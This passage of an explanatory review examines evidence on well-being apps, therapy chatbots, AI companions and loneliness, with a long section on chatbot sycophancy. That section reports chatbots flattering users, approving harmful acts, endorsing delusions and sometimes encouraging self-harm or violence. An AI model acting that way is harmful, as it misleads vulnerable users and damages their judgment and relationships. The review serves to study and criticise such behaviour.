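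The figure of 1.04 also depends on a guess about the people who dropped out. Nearly everyone was still reporting at two weeks, when the average had risen by about four points, so many of those who left later had probably gained something. Some may have quit because they felt better, and others because the app was making them feel worse.

Measuring the app's effect requires a control group of similar people who don't use it. Even perfect records of users' moods would not be enough, because low moods often lift anyway. If the control group also gained 10 points, the app had almost no effect. If the control group lost two points, a gain of 1.04 would understate the app's benefit.

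Carpenter and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing each user with themselves. Positive emotion was about 1.26 points higher after two weeks of daily use than after a period without use. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, but someone having a good fortnight may be more likely to open the app. The difference is also tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

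At least one of the authors was affiliated with Happify, and one designed the questionnaire for the app. A company's employees can do honest research on its product, but they have to make choices that affect the result, such as whom to count. *The Effects of a Digital Well-Being Intervention on Patients With Chronic Conditions* (Parks, Williams and colleagues, 2020), whose authors also included Happify staff, began with 6,801 new users and kept 821, leaving out people who never did an activity or had less than six weeks' exposure to the app.

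Parks and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which people who used Happify as recommended improved more than a comparison group. Singling out these users undoes much of the randomisation, because people who stick to a programme may already be more motivated or less distressed. A fair analysis includes everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they used it, as the Flourish trial's did.

### Therapy from a chatbot

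Therapy chatbots have produced larger effects, at least on depression. In the Therabot trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They gave 106 the chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by 2.63 on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). People on the waiting list therefore improved more than two-fifths as much without the chatbot.

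Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 per cent reduction in symptoms, but this is the change within the chatbot group alone. The 3.5-point difference between the chatbot and control groups is the better estimate of what Therabot added, and it is still a good result for a month's use.

Symptoms were still lower after eight weeks, but participants could use Therabot throughout, so the trial did not test whether the benefit lasts after people stop using the chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. It also calls for a comparison with an active control.

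A larger trial in 2026 made such a comparison. University students in distress used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks, attended group therapy or were put on a waiting list. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that 331 students were in group therapy, which met for 90 minutes a week with psychologists, and 328 were on the waiting list. At the end, anxiety was lower in the AI group than in the therapy group, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The researchers tested the students again three months later. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, which seems to describe the same trial, found that the AI group still had the advantage in anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction at follow-up.

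This is better evidence of a lasting benefit than Therabot's, because the AI was compared with a real treatment. But the group therapy may not have been very effective. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, only about 10 per cent of those in group therapy had dropped below that level by the end, compared with 57 per cent of those using the AI. Students could also message the AI at any hour, so convenience may explain some of its success.

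Smaller trials have been less encouraging. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, but neither clearly outperformed the other or had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to rule out an advantage for the specialised chatbot, but the similar results may mean that people benefit from describing their troubles to any attentive listener.

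In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, some London patients waiting for talking therapy got Wysa and others did not. Their depression scores changed by almost the same amount, 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without. Only 76 people took part, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of them. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, anxiety fell both among young adults who got CBT from an AI and among those who got it from a peer counsellor. When the researchers counted everyone, neither group did significantly better than people who got nothing.

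Pooled results show a larger benefit from chatbots for depression than for anxiety or well-being. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten studies and a practically negligible 0.03 for anxiety across eight. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports a similar average of 0.46 for depression, but the margin of error includes zero. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* cites an earlier review of 32 trials that found a short-term benefit of 0.27 for well-being.

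### When feedback on good moments made no difference

Many apps track the user's mood on the theory that people who can see what makes them feel good will do more of it. *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect* (Hartmann, Wichers and colleagues, 2015) reports a Dutch trial that tested this idea far more carefully than most apps do.

The 102 participants were outpatients taking medication for depression. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

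- **Feedback** (33 people). For six weeks, a handheld device beeped ten times a day on three days a week, and patients rated how cheerful, enthusiastic, relaxed and satisfied they felt. Once a week, a psychologist or psychiatrist spent about 50 minutes showing them graphs of their positive emotions and of the activities, events and company that went with them.
- **Self-monitoring** (36 people). These patients used the device in the same way and also had a weekly session, but the researcher only interviewed them about their symptoms and gave no feedback.
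- **Usual care** (33 people). These patients carried on with their existing treatment.

All three groups used the device for five days before and five days after the six weeks. On a scale from 1 to 7, average positive emotion rose by 0.3 points with feedback, 0.1 with self-monitoring and 0.2 with usual care. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). Positive emotion did not rise faster with feedback during the six weeks either.

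Feedback also did not clearly reduce negative emotion. The self-monitoring group improved on that measure compared with usual care, but those patients also talked to someone every week, so the researchers could not tell whether the monitoring or the conversations helped.

The feedback may have had a delayed benefit. In an earlier report on the same patients, depressive symptoms fell steadily over the six months after the feedback, but not in the other groups. Patients may have needed time to act on what they had learned, and by then nobody was measuring their daily emotions. Or the feedback may have relieved depression in some way other than by making good moments more frequent. Either way, it did not backfire, as displays of stress during a task can.

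### How many people does a trial need?

The Dutch team planned for 120 patients, enough to detect a useful change in depression scores, but recruited fewer. A trial of that size can easily miss a small effect on mood. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if the app does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or 392 people per group.

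The 392 people per group must still be in the trial at follow-up. In the trials that Kraiss and colleagues reviewed, 28 per cent of the people with an app had dropped out by the end of the programme, which lasted six weeks on average. More will leave before a follow-up months later. If 40 per cent have left by then, the researchers must recruit about 653 people per group (392 ÷ 0.6), or roughly 1,300 in all. To detect an effect of 0.15, which Gordon and colleagues found for well-being against active controls, they would need to recruit about 1,160 per group at the same dropout rate.

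The typical trial in that review had 99 people in total. A trial with 50 people in each group and no dropouts would detect an effect of 0.2 about one time in six. Pooling many small trials partly makes up for this, but only if researchers also publish the trials with disappointing results.

Recruiting extra people replaces those who drop out but doesn't remove the bias from attrition, so researchers also need to keep surveying people who stop using the app. A good control group would get an equally attractive app with neutral content, and a test of lasting benefit would measure everyone again six months or a year after access ends. Of the trials described here, the one that compared AI with group therapy comes closest in size. Groups of about 330 are large enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.22 if nobody drops out.

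## What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

Unlike a mirror that praises its owner's scarf, a chatbot can tell a user that he was right to shout at his sister. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had sought relationship advice from AI. The chatbot's answer may affect what the user does next, which can also affect the other person in the relationship.

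Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. A chatbot can agree with a false claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France." It can approve of something the user did, which Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy. It can also praise the user or their work more than either deserves.

Agreeing with users, praising them and taking their side don't always go together. If a user says they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still takes their side. A chatbot can also call a question brilliant while rejecting its premise. This is one reason Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Praise* that praise needs to be measured separately. "I understand why you feel that way" isn't necessarily sycophantic, because it acknowledges a feeling without judging whether the user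 is right.

The word "warranted" in the definition is hard to apply to personal disputes. Researchers can look up a fact such as the capital of France, but they need an outside judge to decide whether a chatbot was too kind about a family quarrel, and their results depend on whom they pick.

### How training rewards agreement

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Much of it seems to come from the way developers turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot:

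1. The model writes several replies to the same message, and people rate them or choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, because people cannot rate millions of replies.
3. The chatbot writes more replies, the second model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

These training steps don't distinguish between replies people like because they are right and replies people like because they are pleasant. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer a sycophantic reply to a truthful one, and that models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rate the sycophantic reply higher too. Even a slight preference matters because training applies it repeatedly.

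Developers usually combine several scores, and the weight given to each affects which reply scores higher overall. For example, if a user asks about a weak business plan, a candid reply might score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply might score 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

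OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

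OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users. Within days, the company regretted relying on users' approval, which earlier sections gave reasons to distrust as evidence of benefit.

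OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The only detailed explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

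### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots also approve of users far more readily than people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of messages. The averages below come from the rates for each model in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title.

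| What the messages described | Number of messages | Approval by human advisers | Average approval by chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal matters on which people wanted advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Quarrels for which readers blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

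The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the numbers only fit if this means 49 percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. On the requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time and chatbots 87%, a gap of 48 points, so the chatbots were more than twice as likely to approve. The 49 appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points, with human approval counted as zero for the quarrels and the harmful acts.

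The figures also look more dramatic than they are because the researchers left out replies that took no clear position, which made up most of the replies to the requests for advice. When every reply is counted, GPT-5 openly approved in about 39 per cent of cases and human advisers in about 12 per cent. The gap is still large, but the 87 per cent figure overstates how often a user would read open approval.

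The quarrels have a different weakness, because the researchers chose only writers whom readers had blamed. Human approval is therefore zero by design, and a chatbot that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. Reddit readers may also be harsher than most people, although the researchers report that the result held when they used other judges. Even so, when the models had to give a one-word verdict on these cases, on average they agreed with the readers only about as often as a coin toss would.

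### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see what such approval does. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the person who posted. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not.

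In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, with both staying polite and empathic. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made to these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

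| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect, since they knew more about the quarrel than the chatbot did. Judging by the margins of error, the effect sizes in the live chats were roughly 0.6 for feeling right and 0.25 for making amends. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

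Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Similarly, players in Fogg and Nass's guessing game enjoyed praise they knew to be empty. The sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. One possible reason for the change in attitude is that the chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of these replies.

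An important limitation is that the study had no neutral chatbot, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from sycophantic replies making people surer of themselves and how much from critical replies making them less sure. There was a good reason to leave out "neutral" replies, because the researchers had found that people often took them as approval.

It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned everyone's behaviour regardless of what they had done. Some participants who ended up less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment is strong evidence that a short chat can change how people judge their own conduct, even in events they lived through, but the argument that this does harm depends on the separate finding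 that chatbots approve too easily. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether participants later acted on them.

### Compared with no advice at all

One experiment suggests that a sycophantic adviser can still be better than none. Human Progress quotes the abstract of a study in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations. The chatbot advising them was measurably sycophantic. It flattered them and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed expected this to push people further in the same direction, but on average the advice moved them away from their initial leaning.

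Even a one-sided list of considerations may have included something people had not thought of. If so, the result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that opposed it. The choices came from economics and the social sciences, where people may care less about having been right than in a family argument. The conversations could also be very short. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which seems to be the full paper, reports that participants got a ready-made opening message and could leave after two and a half minutes.

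### "Better than average"

Agreement can also change how people see themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, three groups of Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the first group's views and question the second group's, and gave it no special instructions for the third. A fourth group talked to it about cats and dogs.

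People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They were also more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and also used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

The effect on self-ratings is striking because the researchers had asked the chatbot to affirm people's political opinions, not their intelligence. Research on compliments has found that people who doubt themselves tend to argue with direct praise. They have less to argue with when a chatbot says they raised a good point about background checks, and they can conclude for themselves that they are intelligent. This explanation is only a guess, and the effect of a brief chat may fade as quickly as the pleasure of a compliment. Most people already rate themselves above average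 on desirable traits, so the chatbot probably made an existing error worse.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave participants facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed with them. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, and validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore make a chatbot less enjoyable but about as misleading.

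*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a chatbot can mislead someone with true facts. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her manager dislikes her. She tells a chatbot, which lists three things the manager did that fit her suspicion. If each were twice as likely from a hostile manager as from a friendly one, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 8:1 (2 × 2 × 2), or about 89 per cent. But the chatbot picked the three things because they fitted, and it would have found three whatever the manager thought of her, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Even someone who is neither vain nor gullible can make this mistake if she takes the examples for a fair sample.

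### Do people want a chatbot that agrees?

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the sycophantic replies and rated their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that companies have little reason to make chatbots less sycophantic. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and they considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

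These numbers also allow a more hopeful reading. The critical chatbot in the live chat told people they had behaved unacceptably, whatever they had done, yet they rated its replies only about 9 per cent lower. The drop would presumably be smaller for a chatbot that criticised people only when they deserved it.

Users might also give higher ratings to a chatbot that validates them but spend more time talking to one that challenges them. A company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would then pick the first, while one that tracks how long people use it might pick the second. Neither ratings nor time spent would show which chatbot did users more good, since people can spend a long time on an argument that annoys them.

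Flattery can even lower users' trust in a chatbot. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang found that agreeing with users raised their trust in a chatbot with a neutral manner but lowered it in a friendly one, which came across as less genuine. In a weaker result in the same direction, Cheng and colleagues found that approval did less to make people see a chatbot as honest and well-meaning when its style was warm and human-like. Users may accept agreement from a chatbot that sounds like an impartial expert but suspect a friendly one of trying to win them over. If that is right, sycophancy is most persuasive when it sounds least like flattery.

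### Nineteen people who came to harm

In a few cases, chatbots have gone along with users' delusional beliefs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide.

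The researchers had another AI model label each message and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages by one count and more than 80 per cent by another. In 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

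The chatbots also responded unreliably in emergencies. Users wrote about suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged it or pointed users to help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time. These percentages come from small numbers of messages, but even a few replies that encourage harm are serious.

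Psychologists have a plausible account of how agreement could feed a delusion. Moore and colleagues cite clinical models in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to harden into a delusion when other people validate it instead of checking it against reality. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of the same process. A user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which it also affirms. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can end up confident in something false. This shows that the spiral is possible but doesn't estimate how many users enter one.

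The chat logs cannot settle that either. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, and had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots without trouble. Their logs can therefore show how the harm unfolds, but not how often it occurs. If GPT-4o was just as sycophantic with everyone, something else must help to explain why these users became deluded and others did not. Some may already have been unwell, and a deluded person may get a chatbot to agree by insisting.

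The counts of sycophancy are also on the high side, because they include messages in which the chatbot summarised what the user had just said, as good listeners do. These summaries made up 36 per cent of the total. The logs still show that widely used chatbots endorsed delusions at length in real conversations with people who were in danger, and a company can act on that without knowing how often it happens.

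### When the user's side is the right one

Many people who ask a chatbot whether they did something wrong did nothing wrong, and telling them so is accurate rather than flattering. A chatbot trained to find fault would wrongly blame these people, and testing it only on people who were at fault would not reveal the problem.

Human advice is not always worth copying, either. One message in Cheng and colleagues' preprint came from someone who had grown close to a much younger coworker with a pregnant girlfriend. The human reply included "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude wrote that it could hear the writer's pain, and that creating distance showed integrity. The human may well have been the better judge of the conduct, but someone in distress is unlikely to take advice that begins with an insult.

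People who are upset may need someone to acknowledge how they feel before they can think about what they did. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper that mostly warns about sycophancy, accepts that sycophancy can provide emotional support in the short term. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts, and the feelings behind them, can help patients. The chatbots in their logs acknowledged such feelings in two-thirds of cases. The researchers count this as an appropriate response, but they object to chatbots going along with a plan to act on those thoughts.

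A chatbot can therefore comfort a person without approving of what they did. Cheng and colleagues gave their critical chatbot only a few lines of instructions to do this. OpenAI says it removed much of the harm overnight by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions, before it had restored the old model. Sycophancy also varied a great deal between models of the same period, so training doesn't have to make a model as sycophantic as the worst of them. Among replies that took a position on the harmful acts, the share that approved ranged from 22 per cent for a model from Qwen to 71 per cent for one from DeepSeek, both Chinese developers.

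### Have newer chatbots improved?

GPT-5 improved somewhat on GPT-4o in its replies about harmful acts, but not in ordinary advice, where most people would notice. Among replies that took a position, approval of harmful acts fell from 67 to 57 per cent, and GPT-5 took no position on 92 per cent of the harmful acts. On ordinary requests for advice, approval was 91 per cent for both models. Moore and colleagues' logs also contain sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5, but there are too few of these chats to compare the two models.

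Vennemeyer and colleagues tested more recent models, and measured praise instead of approval. The same words can be fair to one person and absurd to another. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a sum, but sounds odd to an engineer who has solved the same one. Their measure therefore subtracts the praise a person deserves from the praise the chatbot gives:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if the result is negative)

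Better writing warrants more praise, but the same writing warrants less if the user is expected to be more able. The measure also scores praise for the person, the process and the result separately, because research on children suggests that these types of praise have different effects.

| Model | Replies with excessive praise, all topics | Replies with excessive praise, moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
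| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

The average over all topics depends heavily on which topics the researchers included. For Claude, the rate was 1.3 per cent on economics questions and 0.3 per cent on chemistry. Praise was common on questions without an answer key, the kind people also ask chatbots about their own lives. When a user who was supposed to be a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude said it had a "poetic, contemplative quality".

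What counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste. The researchers set the scale using their own judgements, and two experienced schoolteachers who independently labelled the replies agreed with them only moderately. The comparison between topics should be more reliable than the exact percentages, because a stricter or more lenient judge would shift the percentages for all topics in the same direction.

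These results don't show whether chatbots approve of users' conduct less than they did in 2025, because none of these studies ran Cheng and colleagues' test on the newer models. Companies have since released even newer ones. Most tests of sycophancy also use a single message or a short exchange, whereas the people in Moore and colleagues' logs often kept talking for months. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model.

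## Does a supportive AI companion reduce loneliness over time?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Companies designed apps such as Replika and Character.AI for this purpose, and some people use ChatGPT the same way. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million and cites a survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 13 per cent used one daily.

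Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. Researchers often measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate statements such as "I feel left out". For most people the feeling comes and goes, but some have it for years. An AI companion could therefore relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making them any less lonely a month later.

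Results differ with the length of the study. People feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. In trials of two or three weeks, companions did not reduce loneliness more than journaling or word games did, but in a six-week trial, people who used a companion were less lonely than people who had no app. Over a year, people who use chatbots more for company tend to be slightly worse off, but it is unclear whether the chatbots are the cause.

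### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

For the main experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), the researchers built a companion called Jessie on a version of GPT-3, an early language model, and told it to be creative, interesting and very talkative. They recruited 601 people online and had them spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

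| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI companion Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, with an effect size of roughly 0.25 in both cases. But the person was a stranger, another paid participant, so the result doesn't show that Jessie helps as much as a friend would.

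The size of the benefit depends on what Jessie is compared with. If a fall of 6.8 points is an effect size of 0.25, the standard deviation is about 27 points. Jessie's advantage was 3.7 points (about 0.14 standard deviations) over YouTube and 11.7 points (about 0.43) over doing nothing. The people who did nothing had to spend 15 minutes without a device, a pet or anyone to talk to, which made them lonelier. Few people spend a lonely evening like that, so YouTube seems the more realistic comparison.

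The people who thought Jessie was human improved most, but this result is the least reliable because the researchers kept only the 37 per cent who believed it, who may differ from the rest. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. One confusing question seems to have caused most of these failures, and the results held when the researchers included those people. People felt less lonely after talking to Jessie than they had expected to, so high expectations probably don't explain the improvement.

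De Freitas and colleagues think companions work by making people feel heard, which means feeling that someone received their words with attention, empathy and respect. In a later experiment, they compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot limited to basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This is plausible, although people whose mood has just lifted may also be more willing to say the chatbot listened.

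In another experiment, a companion reduced people's loneliness throughout seven days of use. De Freitas adds in the 2026 review that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next. Someone could therefore feel less lonely after each chat and still end the week as lonely as they began.

### Two weeks of texting

In a longer study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a peer were less lonely on day 15, and Sam was no more effective than the journal.

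Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But Sam did less to relieve loneliness than an unfamiliar first-year student. Li's explanation is that people need to give care as well as receive it. Students were more likely to return a partner's kindness when the partner was human, and Li thinks this made them feel that they mattered.

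The trial didn't test that explanation separately. A simpler one is that a fellow first-year can become a friend, or at least someone to sit with at lunch. De Freitas makes two further objections, that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. De Freitas's own experiments had favoured companions, but the objections are fair. The students' earlier meeting cannot explain why Sam did no better than a single written sentence, though Sam's poor memory might.

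Li (2025) notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis on the same trial, that the researchers registered the study in advance. But with about 99 students in each group, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so Sam may have reduced loneliness a little without the trial showing it.

### Three weeks of Replika

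In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and kept to the task on more than six days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of how people feel about their friends, family and community.

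After one week and again after two, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, scoring about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with about 1.5. The difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be beneficial if it led users to contact someone. However, the questions covered only whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so Replika may have made users more sociable or just reminded them of what they lacked.

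People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score higher on social health. Users can believe that a companion has improved their friendships even when questionnaires don't detect an improvement, so testimonials are weak evidence of a benefit.

Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 22 per cent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game players. In an older study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and they liked it less and confided in it less as time went on. Mitsuku was far cruder than current chatbots, but neither result suggests that an ordinary person who tries a companion for a few weeks is likely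 to form a habit.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In the largest trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI compared different ways of using a chatbot (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

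In the October 2025 version of the paper, none of these assigned conditions had a significant effect, so a personal conversation with a lively voice was not clearly better or worse for people than typing about impersonal topics. The trial did not test whether people would have been better off without ChatGPT, because every participant used it. Guingrich and Graziano note that participants overall became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but both changes could have happened anyway.

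In the paper's more alarming result, participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer than the required five minutes a day tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. People having a bad month may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot, and more time to do it.

An earlier account of the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favorable to voice. It reported that people with a voice version did better once the researchers adjusted for how long they used it. The October version is the better guide because that adjustment is risky. A voice may itself change how long people talk, so comparing only people with similar amounts of use partly undoes the random assignment.

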